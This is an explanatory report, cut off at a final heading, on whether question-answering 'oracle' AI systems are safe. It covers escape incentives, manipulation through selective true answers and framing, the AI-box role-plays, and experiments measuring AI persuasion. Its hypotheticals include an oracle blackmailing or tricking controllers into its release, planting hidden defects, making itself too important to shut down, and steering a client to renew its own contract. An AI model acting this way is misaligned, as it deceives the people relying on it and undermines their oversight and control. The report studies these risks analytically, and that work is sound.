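# Using an oracle AI's answers safely: limiting the questions, checking the answers and the risk of manipulation

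## What is an oracle AI, and why is answering questions not automatically safe?

An oracle AI is an AI system intended to affect the world only through its answers to questions. It doesn't control a robot arm or a bank account, and people decide what to do with its answers. AI safety researchers have discussed the design since the 2000s, mostly as a way to get help from a machine far more intelligent than its owners without giving it any power to act. A pocket calculator already fits the definition for arithmetic, but the systems under debate would take questions on nearly anything, from next year's grain harvest to the side effects of a new drug.

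In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared the oracle with two other designs, the genie and the sovereign. According to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, a genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one, while a sovereign acts on its own to pursue goals that may run far into the future. If the problem were malaria in a river district, an oracle would answer a question about which measures would cut cases most. A genie ordered to halve the cases would buy nets, hire sprayers and then stop. A sovereign with the goal of keeping people healthy would act without an order, and might still be working ten years later on projects nobody had asked for.

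Bostrom thought each of these designs could more or less imitate the others. For example, if an oracle writes a plan in four hundred steps and a staff carries out every step without asking why, the oracle and the staff together amount to a genie. An oracle differs from a genie only in that a person decides whether to act on its answer, so the safety of the design depends on how much judgment that person actually exercises.

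### Where the idea came from

LessWrong, an online forum that hosted much of the early debate, credits Bostrom with the name. The idea was already familiar by 2008, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligent machines, complained in the essay *Dreams of Friendliness* that people kept reinventing it, usually on the assumption that an AI that only answered questions would need no goals. Yudkowsky argued that right answers are a tiny fraction of possible answers, so a system that finds them has to run a powerful search. That search needs at least the goal of answering, which would lead to subgoals such as gathering information. People still dispute whether this makes every oracle an agent in a worrying sense.

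*Thinking inside the box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, examines the proposal at length and cautiously favours it, concluding that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. Armstrong's companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, explains the design's advantages. A machine without access to a factory loses many ways of escaping. More interestingly, people with different values could agree on what a safe oracle is. If libertarians, communists, environmentalists and several churches each set out to build an autonomous AI that they considered safe, each group would have to put its own values into the machine, and the results would differ wildly. But they would all describe a safe oracle as an AI that stays in its box and answers accurately. Armstrong expected this much shorter specification to be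 much easier to meet.

Armstrong asked readers not to take the argument too literally, and telling an oracle to answer "accurately" does leave part of the task unspecified. A yes-or-no question has one accurate answer, but an open question such as "What should we know about this treaty?" has thousands. To choose among them, the system needs some standard of what matters, which brings back part of the disagreement that the oracle was supposed to avoid.

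The idea returned in 2025, when *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and co-authors, proposed a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but does not act, and described it as similar to earlier oracles. Earlier work mostly asked how to contain a finished superintelligence. The main difference in the follow-up, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), is that it proposes training the system so that it is very unlikely to develop preferences about the world in the first place.

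### Why confinement is not enough

Even if engineers close every other channel to the outside, "the AI can affect the world through its answers," as Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) write in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. A skilled enough oracle might trick, bribe or blackmail its controllers into giving it more control. It might also give answers that slowly led to its release without anyone noticing. Armstrong's earlier paper adds that, without ever discussing its release, the oracle could supply designs for brilliant technology with a hidden defect, or become so important to the economy that nobody dared to switch it off. Persuasion has worked in informal role-plays, where a person playing the confined AI has talked the gatekeeper into letting it out.

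Armstrong and O'Rourke turn this into a small model. The oracle is an agent that maximises reward, and it gets the highest possible reward by escaping. At least one of its possible outputs would eventually cause people to release it, so an intelligent agent chooses that output. This conclusion follows directly from the assumptions, so the model does not estimate how likely a real system is to have such a goal. Armstrong and O'Rourke admit that nobody knows how powerful such systems will be or how easily answers can manipulate people. They assume the worst case because they reason that a safeguard that works there will also work in milder cases. They give news aggregators that feed readers stories reinforcing their existing views as an example of a mild case that already exists.

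Stronger containment cannot remove this difficulty, because an oracle is useful only if people see its answers, and those answers can then influence them. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026), a paper on forecasts that change the events they predict, points out that people consult an oracle because they want to be informed, and therefore influenced, by what they read.

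### Four ways an answer can do harm

The simplest way an answer can cause harm is through an unintended error, when the system lacks data or computing time and returns something false. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covers a study in which researchers asked four major chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. A voter who gets the wrong registration deadline may lose a vote, even if nothing in the system's training favoured that result.

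A true answer can also be dangerous. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, uses that term for risks from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. For example, a well-meaning virologist might ask which mutations would help a bird flu virus spread between people, get a correct list, and publish it.

Bostrom's chapter on oracles also acknowledges that an owner could misuse an oracle that works exactly as its builders intended. For example, a general planning a coup could ask which garrison commanders would stay in their barracks and receive an excellent forecast.

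Finally, the system may select an answer for its effect on the listener. Suppose a company asks its oracle whether to renew the oracle's own contract, and training has favoured answers that keep customers. The oracle describes the real cost of switching at length and leaves out a cheaper rival. Every sentence in its answer may be true. The rest of this report focuses mainly on this kind of selection, because the usual remedies for the other harms do little against it. More data will not help when the system could already have given a fairer answer, and vetting the owner does not stop the system from steering that owner.

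It can be hard to tell a steered answer from a mistaken one. Bengio and colleagues, whose safety argument sets aside both honest mistakes and deliberate misuse, offer a partial test. Serious harm through steering would need errors that fit together across many questions, which ordinary mistakes have no reason to do. That seems right, but biased data can also push many honest answers in the same direction.

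### Reward, training and misalignment

Training can lead a system to select answers for their effect without anyone having planned it. A modern AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers. During training, a program runs the model on many examples, grades the outputs and adjusts the numbers to make outputs with good grades more likely. In reinforcement learning, one common kind of training, the grade is called reward. Reward is a signal to the training program, not something the model receives or necessarily wants. But behaviour that earned good grades tends to persist, including behaviour that the people who set the grades never had in mind. Bengio and colleagues call a system misaligned if its outputs systematically steer decisions towards outcomes that its developers and users did not intend.

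Chat models show the mechanism in everyday use. Developers train them partly on the preferences of human evaluators, so an answer's effect on its reader directly affects its grade. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the research organisation behind the Bengio proposal, traces sycophancy to this source, because developers build the models as assistants that are supposed to please, and a model trained to please will tend to tell people what they like to hear.

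Nobody built these models as oracles, but many people use them as advisers. In *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, Hsu describes researchers studying voters' growing reliance on the models for information about political races. One voter told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he did not have the time or desire to do his usual research, and that he respected the chatbot's intelligence. Experts warned in the same article that confident-sounding answers may discourage users from checking the claims.

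### Grading a forecast so that honesty pays

An obvious fix is to grade answers for accuracy instead of approval. Grading forecasts takes some care, because a forecast of a 70% chance of rain is not exactly wrong if the day stays dry, and a careless grading scheme can reward exaggeration. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits Glenn Brier with the first attempt, in 1950, at a score that a dishonest forecaster could not game. Brier's quadratic score is a penalty, so lower is better. It equals (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the reported probability and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

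Now take a forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is 70% and wonders whether to report 90% so as to sound more decisive. By her own lights, her expected penalties are:

- for reporting 70%: 0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21
- for reporting 90%: 0.7 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.007 + 0.243 = 0.25

Exaggerating lowers her penalty on wet days but raises it by more on dry ones. If she believes *q* and reports *p*, her expected penalty is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². Her report doesn't affect the first term, and the second is zero only when she reports exactly what she believes, so any other report raises her expected penalty. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting her true belief, and strictly proper if no other report does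 as well. Some sensible-looking rules are not proper. If the penalty were the unsquared distance between *p* and *y*, a forecaster who believed 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70%, 0.34 for 90% and 0.30 for claiming certainty.

Proper scoring rules seem a natural way to train an oracle, and Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) consider this use in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. They also note that language models already learn from one such rule, the logarithmic score. However, that score applies to predictions of the next piece of text. As LawZero explains in its essay, the resulting probabilities measure how likely a string of words is to continue in a certain way, not how likely a claim is to be true.

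The calculation also assumes that the probability stays at 0.7 whatever the forecaster reports, which is reasonable for rain. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, while its readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. In that case the report influences the probability against which it will be graded, so the guarantee of honesty no longer applies.

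### From a question to an action

Suppose that in August a health ministry wants to know whether demand for flu vaccine will exceed two million doses this winter. It has to place its order by October.

Before anyone at the ministry asks a question, the developers have already chosen the training data and how answers are graded. These choices determine whether the effects of past answers could shape the system. Safeguards at this stage aim to leave the system with no incentive to steer events through its answers. Bengio and colleagues, for example, require that the consequences of deployed answers never influence how the model is updated or selected.

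Next, the ministry chooses its question. It could ask whether demand will pass two million doses, and anyone could check the answer by spring. The answer to "How should we run the winter campaign?" can't be checked that way, and it is likely to be long and full of choices that nobody at the ministry made. A question restriction is any rule about which questions people may ask an oracle, who may ask them, or in what order.

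The form of the answer matters too. The ministry could ask for a single probability or for three pages of advice with arguments. Armstrong's 2013 paper considers an oracle limited to "yes", "no" and "undetermined", which would leave little room for persuasion, although the content of even these answers could push events in one direction. A bare probability, however, gives the ministry's experts no reasoning to examine.

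Answer review covers every check made before anyone relies on the answer. An epidemiologist might compare the forecast with the last ten winters, or put the same question to a second system. Armstrong suggests testing a random sample of answers, drawn only after the oracle has replied, so that it cannot behave well on the test questions alone. Software can do some of the checking. In the Bengio design, a scaffold (ordinary code around the model) obtains the probability that releasing an answer would cause some specified harm, and withholds the answer if the added risk is too high.

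The remaining stage is the decision, when an official has to turn the oracle's answer of 80% into an order. If the ministry bought in two batches, with the second in November after the first clinics had reported, it could correct a bad forecast cheaply, which it could not do with a single order that it cannot cancel. If the official habitually signs whatever order the forecast implies, nobody is making a decision at this stage, and any safeguard has to come earlier.

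## How can a true answer still steer a decision?

Suppose a town council asks an oracle whether to repair its old road bridge or replace it. An engineer could check every sentence of the reply and find no errors, yet the reply might still determine what the council decides. The oracle has to leave out most of the relevant facts, choose an order for the rest, and choose between equally accurate terms. Any of these choices can push the council toward one option.

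Several words for such influence overlap in ordinary speech. Informing the council means giving it true, relevant information so that its beliefs become more accurate, whichever way it then votes. Persuading it means trying to get it to vote a particular way. Kamenica's (2019) review of the economics of persuasion defines persuasion as influencing behaviour by providing information, and assumes that listeners understand where the information came from and reason correctly about it. Persuasion in this sense can be entirely honest, and an engineer who thinks the bridge is about to collapse should try to persuade the council.

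Deceiving someone means leading them into a false belief, which a speaker can do with true sentences. If nobody has inspected the bridge since 2019, and the oracle writes that no inspection since then has found a crack, it has deceived the council. Manipulation is harder to define, but it means influencing a decision in a way that bypasses or exploits the person's judgment, whether or not the speaker's statements are true. Deception usually counts as manipulation, and so do many other tactics, though philosophers disagree about which.

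### What counts as manipulation?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) sorts most theories into three families. In the first, manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this covers little besides hypnosis, so some philosophers prefer to speak of hidden influence, which people don't notice and could not easily notice. But guilt trips and nagging are done openly, and most people would call them manipulative. In the second family, manipulation is trickery that gets someone to adopt a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, an unwarranted fear, or too much attention to something that matters little. In the third, it is pressure that falls short of coercion. Some philosophers count either trickery or pressure as manipulation. Robert Noggle argues that both work by inducing mistakes, while Shlomo Cohen doubts that any strict definition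 will cover every case.

Suppose a surgeon thinks that a patient should not have a back operation. She lists all the risks correctly but spends most of the conversation on paralysis, which is a real but very rare risk. The patient can hear which risk she is stressing, thinks it over and declines. If manipulation is hidden influence, whether she manipulated him depends on whether he realised that she was stressing paralysis to get a "no". If manipulation is trickery, it depends on whether paralysis deserved that much of his attention, and for a patient with only mild pain it may have. Some supporters of the trickery view ask whether the surgeon herself thought the emphasis was misleading, while others ask whether it really was. A surgeon who sincerely overrates the risk is not manipulating her patient by the first test, but may be by the second.

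A pension adviser might describe three funds accurately but never mention a fourth, which would suit his client better but pays him no commission. If she reasonably assumes that he has searched the market for her, his silence gives her a false belief, and he has deceived her. If a sign on his desk states that he sells only one firm's funds, it is harder to say he deceived her, although she may end up with the same bad fund. Whether he deceived her depends largely on what she is entitled to infer from his silence. Custom and law settle much of that for pension advisers, but there is no such custom yet for oracles.

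Suppose the council asks its oracle, "Is the bridge safe?" The true answer is yes if the question is about this winter's traffic, but no if it is about the current building code. Suppose also that training has biased the oracle towards repair, and it replies "yes" without mentioning the code. Any councillor who had the code in mind now wrongly believes that the bridge meets it. If the oracle had replied "yes, for this winter's traffic", she could have asked about the code. The councillors cannot tell from the reply whether the oracle chose the traffic reading because it favoured repair or because that is the more common meaning of "safe".

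### Does manipulation require intent?

The philosopher Marcia Baron thinks manipulation does not require scheming, though people who complain of it usually have a schemer in mind. In her view, a manipulator need only want someone to do something and be reckless about how to get them to do it, and may be unaware of this. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who sends extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. The gifts are an attempt to make them feel guilty, although Joan does not consciously intend that.

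The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses a case closer to an oracle. A program tries out many versions of a website and keeps the ones that get more visitors to buy a product or vote for a candidate. It may well end up using tricks that we would call manipulation if a person had chosen them, yet the program has no human intentions. Some would conclude that manipulation does not require intent, and others that the program does not manipulate. A compromise is that it manipulates only in a looser sense. Michael Klenk proposes that manipulating someone means influencing them without caring whether the method shows them good reasons. The program manipulates by that test, and so would an oracle that had learned to write whatever customers approve of. One could also blame a designer who took too little care.

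A definition of manipulation that doesn't require intent seems more useful to a council deciding whether to rely on an answer, because the council would sign the same bad contract whether or not the oracle intended to manipulate it. Anne Barnhill suggests that people doing applied work often don't need an agreed definition. They can identify the feature of an influence that bothers people and ask whether influence with that feature is a problem.

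Still, intent (or something that works like it) matters for choosing safeguards. A system that selects its answers for their effect may find another way to influence the decision if one is blocked, while a system that has only picked up a bad habit of phrasing won't look for a way around the correction. The two could give identical answers when the council asks.

### Selection and omission

The most obvious way to steer a decision with true answers is to choose which facts to report. Suppose ten engineers have inspected the bridge independently, and each report is twice as likely to favour the better option as the worse one. Six reports favour replacement and four favour repair. A reader who starts from even odds and sees all ten should end up at four to one for replacement, because the four reports for repair cancel four of those for replacement, and each of the remaining two doubles the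 odds. If the oracle quotes only the four reports for repair, accurately and in full, and the reader thinks they are the only reports, she ends up at sixteen to one for repair. That is 94% confidence in repair, compared with 20% if she had seen all ten.

*What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) gives the everyday example of a furnace salesman who shows a buyer a chart on which one model has a lower projected lifetime cost. The chart may be accurate, but the buyer doesn't know which other charts he could have shown her.

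A sender who knows the listener can also tailor the choice of facts to her. *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani, 2019) models firms and political campaigns that use what they have learned about each person's preferences to decide what to tell that person. It shows that both sides can benefit, depending partly on how much the senders compete and whether the listener is wary of them. An oracle that has answered the mayor's questions for two years would know which worries influence her decisions, and it may have no competitor.

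An answer can even leave out a whole subject. The council asks about cost and gets a thorough answer that doesn't mention that replacement would close the only road to the hospital for fourteen months. A missing subject may leave no trace, whereas selection sometimes does, as when four quoted reports are numbered 2, 3, 7 and 9 and the gaps suggest that others exist. An open refusal to answer can also steer a decision, but it is visible.

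### Framing and the disease problem

Framing is the wording, order and emphasis a speaker chooses to present a given set of facts. *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) reports its best-known demonstration. In classroom questionnaires, students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia imagined that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people, and chose between two programmes to fight it. One group read the programmes' outcomes described as lives saved, and another read them described as deaths.

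| Group | Certain programme | Risky programme |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 people) | 200 people saved: 72% chose it | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody: 28% |
| Deaths (155 people) | 400 people die: 22% chose it | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die: 78% |

Both rows describe the same two programmes, since saving 200 of 600 people means that 400 die. Yet support for the certain programme was 50 percentage points lower when the description counted deaths. Tversky and Kahneman explain this with prospect theory, their account of how people judge risky choices. People see outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and the wording shifts that point. Each further life saved or lost also makes less difference to them than the one before. Saving 200 people for sure therefore feels better than a one-third chance of saving 600, while losing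 400 for sure feels worse than a two-thirds chance of losing 600. University faculty and physicians showed the same reversal.

The result has held up well. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated 13 psychological effects with 6,344 people in 36 samples, and this was one of the ten that replicated consistently. Critics have mostly objected to the wording. David Mandel argued that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the certain programme actually better in the first version. Joe and Leif (2013) tested this in *Exactly*, a post on the research blog Data Colada. They added the word "exactly", with about 98 people in each group, and still found a strong effect.

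The framing effect may shrink when people see both versions. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer experiment in which the same participants read the two versions in turn. 71% chose the certain programme when the outcomes were given as lives saved, and 55% when they were given as deaths. Those figures cover only people who passed a fairly hard comprehension question, so careful reading may explain part of the difference from 1981. The paper also mentions an older study by Kühberger in which the effect disappeared once the description of the certain programme gave both the 200 saved and the 400 not saved. Someone reading an oracle's answer will normally see only one version, perhaps with only one of the two numbers.

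McKenzie and colleagues argue that reacting to a frame can be rational, because a speaker's choice of words carries information. In one study, participants describing a research team's record to a manager were more likely to give the number of successes when the team was strong than when it was weak. A manager who hears "30 successes out of 50" is therefore right to think a little better of the team than one who hears "20 failures out of 50", although the two are logically equivalent. They add that nobody has established this explanation for the disease problem. If they are right, people have sensibly learned to treat positive wording as a sign of a speaker's real opinion, and a system that picks wording for its effect can exploit that habit.

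An oracle's owners can reasonably object to a frame that it chose in order to produce a particular decision, even though every answer has some frame. A surgeon has to quote either a 90% survival rate or a 10% fatality rate, and even if she quotes both, one comes first. One defence of deliberate framing is that some frame is therefore unavoidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a man called Jones on a crowded subway train can't avoid bumping into other passengers, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door on purpose. The comparison seems fair for oracles as well.

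### Order, confidence and the list of options

The order of questions can change people's answers. In a 1950 survey, Americans were more willing to admit communist reporters if the interviewer had first asked whether communist countries should admit American ones. Klein and colleagues later repeated the survey with North Korea as the example. Numbers seen early can also influence estimates, an effect known as anchoring. People who had just seen a figure that was clearly too high or too low for the population of Chicago gave estimates closer to that figure, and the effect was stronger in the replication than in the original study. So if an oracle's reply opens with the full price of a new bridge, it may influence what a council regards as expensive for the rest of the evening.

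An accurate statement of confidence can mislead readers who lose sight of a condition it depends on. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between a sure $30 and an 80% chance of $45, and 78% took the sure $30. A second group faced a two-stage game, with a 75% chance of winning nothing in the first stage and the same choice in the second. They had to choose before the game began, and 74% took the $30. A third group saw the game's overall odds, a 25% chance of $30 or a 20% chance of $45, and only 42% chose the $30. The $30 was sure only in the second stage, but people in the two-stage game responded as if the first stage did not exist. An oracle could similarly write that a repair is certain to hold provided the river stays below the 1987 flood mark. A proper scoring rule would grade an explicit probability, but it would not affect which condition the oracle chose to attach to it.

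Whoever lists the options also influences the choice. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, 150 people made two decisions at once. They chose between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people (73%) picked the sure gain and the risky loss, while only 3% picked the opposite pair. But the popular pair adds up to a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760, while the opposite pair gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. The unpopular pair is therefore better, with the same odds but a gain $10 larger and a loss $10 smaller. When 86 other people were shown the combined packages, all of them chose the better one. An oracle that split the bridge project into a question about contractors and a question about loans might similarly lead the council to choose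 a package that no councillor would accept if they saw the combined options side by side.

These studies were mostly small questionnaires about imaginary or minor stakes. They show that the mechanisms exist in ordinary, educated adults, but experiments on AI answers are a better guide to how strongly an oracle would influence people.

### The prosecutor and the judge

These tactics all work best on someone who overlooks something. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that a speaker can steer even a listener who overlooks nothing. In its example, a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible, and a judge wants to reach the right verdict. Both start out believing there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty. The judge considers convicting an innocent person as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence.

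The prosecutor chooses the investigation, meaning which tests to order and which witnesses to question, and the law requires him to report the full result. The judge knows what he chose and why. Without an investigation she always acquits. With a perfect one she convicts the guilty 30%. He does better with an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and also does so for some fraction *x* of innocent defendants. By Bayes's rule, the probability of guilt after an incriminating result is

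0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*x*).

The judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. That requires 0.3 ≥ 0.7*x*, so *x*, the chance that the investigation incriminates an innocent defendant, can be at most 3/7, or about 43%. The prosecutor sets *x* at that limit, which makes the chance of a conviction 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6. Out of 100 defendants, the investigation incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge convicts all 60, even though everyone knows that only 30 are guilty and nobody has lied.

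He cannot get convictions in more than 60% of cases. The judge's probabilities of guilt, averaged over all the results she might see, have to equal the 30% she started with. She convicts only when the probability of guilt is at least 50%, so a higher conviction rate would push the average above 30%.

The prosecutor's investigation does not make the judge right more often. If she had acquitted everyone without hearing any evidence, she would have been right in 70 cases out of 100. With the investigation, she is right about all 40 people she acquits but only 30 of the 60 she convicts, which is also 70. A perfect investigation would have let her decide all 100 cases correctly.

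The trick depends on the judge having to make a yes-or-no decision. If she instead set a fine in proportion to the probability of guilt, the average fine would be the same under every investigation. Many decisions people would bring to an oracle have a threshold like the judge's, such as whether the council should replace the bridge.

This model only partly fits an oracle. It assumes that the prosecutor can't hide or alter the result once he has it. A trained AI is bound to a rule in a somewhat similar way, because training fixes how it turns facts into answers before anyone asks. But an oracle's readers usually don't know its rule, while the judge knows the prosecutor's. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* examines an intermediate case in which a report follows the announced rule with some probability, the sender otherwise chooses what it contains, and the reader can't tell which has happened.

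Tadepalli, an economist, raises a more basic difficulty in *Bayesian persuasion*, an online post that applies the model to persuasive AI. The judge has two possibilities to consider, guilty and innocent, but Tadepalli expects that for most real questions nobody could list all the possible states of the world. That makes it hard to calculate how far a particular oracle could push its readers. This is little reassurance, because readers who cannot list the possibilities are also less able to work out what an answer should make them believe.

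### Treating silence as bad news

The judge in this example has to accept the investigation as it is. Frechette (2017), a talk on experiments with such games, compares it with an older model that makes the opposite assumptions: the sender is not bound to any rule, but the listener can verify whatever the sender chooses to show. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each worked on this model in 1981. Its result is much more hopeful, because a sceptical listener can learn all the facts if the sender can withhold them but not fake them.

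Suppose sellers have products with certified quality scores from 1 to 10, all equally common, and can either show the certificate or withhold it. If they all withheld it, buyers would expect an average score of 5.5, so sellers with a 6 or more would gain by showing theirs. Buyers would then expect an average of 3 from the remaining sellers, so those with a 4 or 5 would show theirs too. The expected score would fall to 2, so sellers with a 3 would show theirs, followed by those with a 2. Economists call this process unravelling. At the end, only sellers with a 1 would have no reason to show their certificates, and buyers would correctly infer their score from their silence.

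By the same logic, if the prosecutor knew the truth and could prove guilt whenever the defendant was guilty, he couldn't steer the judge. The judge would take a lack of proof as a sign of innocence, and convictions would fall from 60% to 30%.

Unravelling requires several conditions to hold at once. The listener must be able to check a disclosed fact, and disclosing and checking it must take little effort. She must know that the sender has the fact and which way the sender wants to push her, so that she can tell what counts as bad news. She must also notice the silence and draw the unfavourable conclusion from it.

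Nearly all of these conditions could fail when an oracle knows far more than its reader. A councillor cannot verify a claim about metal fatigue the way a buyer can check a certificate. A furnace salesman wants to sell a furnace, but possibly nobody knows which option an oracle's answers favour, if any. Any readable answer also leaves out thousands of relevant facts. If the council treated every omission as bad news, it could never use an answer, and it cannot tell the few suspicious omissions from the many innocent ones.

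The argument is much weaker if the oracle could have even one honest reason for silence. Suppose the council will repair the bridge if its foundations are more likely than not to last another twenty years, and it initially puts that chance at 70%. The oracle favours repair and has a conclusive survey in half of all such cases. It reports surveys that find sound foundations and withholds those that find bad ones. In 100 such cases, it is silent in the 50 where it has no survey, 35 of which have sound foundations, and in another 15 where its survey finds bad foundations. The foundations are therefore sound in 35 of the 65 silent cases, or 54%. A perfectly rational council still repairs the bridge in all 65, including the 30 where the foundations are bad. If the council had known that the oracle always had a survey, it could have inferred from silence that the foundations were bad.

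A direct question would help here, but someone on the council would first have to think of the foundations. If the council asked whether the oracle had a foundation survey and what the survey found, the oracle would have to disclose it, lie, or visibly refuse.

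## How strongly do AI answers move people?

For years the best-known evidence on this question was a pair of role-plays from 2002. Yudkowsky was arguing with people who thought a superintelligent AI would be safe if it could only type messages to its makers, and who could not imagine being talked into releasing it. According to Yudkowsky's own account, he offered to play the AI while a sceptic played the gatekeeper. Nathan Russell played the gatekeeper in March and David McFadzean in July. Each typed with Yudkowsky in a private channel for at least two hours, and Yudkowsky would pay Russell $10 or McFadzean $20 if the AI stayed in. Both men let it out, McFadzean after around four hours.

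Yudkowsky wrote down rules after the second game. The gatekeeper has to keep talking but may refuse to let the AI out for any reason or none. The person playing the AI can't offer real money or win through a trick of wording. However, that player decides the result of any test the gatekeeper orders, and can answer a request for a week's delay by announcing that the week has passed.

In a mailing-list reply headed *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, Yudkowsky (2002) explained that he kept the transcripts of the experiments secret so that readers could not tell themselves they would have resisted. But the secrecy also prevents anyone else from checking whether the gatekeepers gave in to an argument that a real AI could use. The two gatekeepers may also have been easier or harder to persuade than most people, because Yudkowsky's policy was to play only against people who advocated boxing an AI and said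 they couldn't imagine losing. He calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

The AI player does not always win. *AI-Box Experiment*, an online summary, lists five games, two of which the gatekeeper won. In *I played as AI in AI Box and it was generally frustrating*, a losing AI player describes a gatekeeper who behaved like a bureaucracy, ruling out suggestions as illegal or going off to consult colleagues. The same gatekeeper still gave the AI access to the medical databases of 500 hospitals. That concession seems more relevant to an oracle than the outcome of the game, because an oracle's owners will rarely be asked to release it but will constantly be deciding whether to follow its suggestions.

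### AI against trained persuaders

Randomised experiments now provide much better evidence. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four of them, with 6,923 participants. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The persuader was either an AI model or a person, and nobody told participants which. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. Most of the human persuaders were competing for a top prize of £1,000, and the debaters among them had also spent about eight paid hours researching the issues.

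| Persuader | Average shift towards the persuader's side |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points |
| Debaters who returned after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 13 points |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but they still lost to it. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group.

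In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the policy experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect of the human persuaders. This is more reassuring about elections than about oracles, because a council that votes on a bridge the week after reading an oracle's answer can't take the vote back when the effect fades.

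The size of the effect also depends on how settled people's views are. Chatbots arguing for a candidate moved voters' ratings by about ten points in Canada and Poland, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*. The shifts were much smaller in the United States, where the largest was nearly four points, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. Even so, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that the seven models they tested on 19,145 people were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, with Claude models the strongest.

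### One conversation or eight weeks

In all these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss a chosen issue with a chatbot that was trying to change their minds. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot with web search and the other usual features, and 3,160 registered voters from three American states used it for four weeks before the experiment began.

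For the next eight weeks, one randomly chosen group used a chatbot that had been secretly instructed to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could raise the subject without arousing suspicion. Everyone else used the unmodified chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

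The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely views are spread within the group). The one open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. If one of the survey questions had been a ballot proposal, the covert campaign would have shifted the vote by 1 percentage point, which was too small to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation by 21.

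One reason is that the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page. When it came up, the relevant sentences totalled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. This scarcity can't be the whole explanation, because users whose habits gave the chatbot more openings had over twice as many persuasive exchanges as those with few, yet their views shifted no more. The covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and was less willing to recommend it.

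This result is less reassuring for an oracle than for a general chatbot, because people consult an oracle about the very decision its answer could steer, whereas the chatbot could make its case only when the conversation allowed it. A smaller test in the same study is closer to the oracle's situation. During the first four weeks, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had instructions either to weigh the pros and cons or to present social media more positively. The positive version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations relative to the balanced one, and the difference was still 0.10 three weeks later. A slanted answer on the subject under discussion had about five times the effect of eight weeks of asides, though the comparison is rough because the topics differ.

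### When the adviser is wrong on purpose

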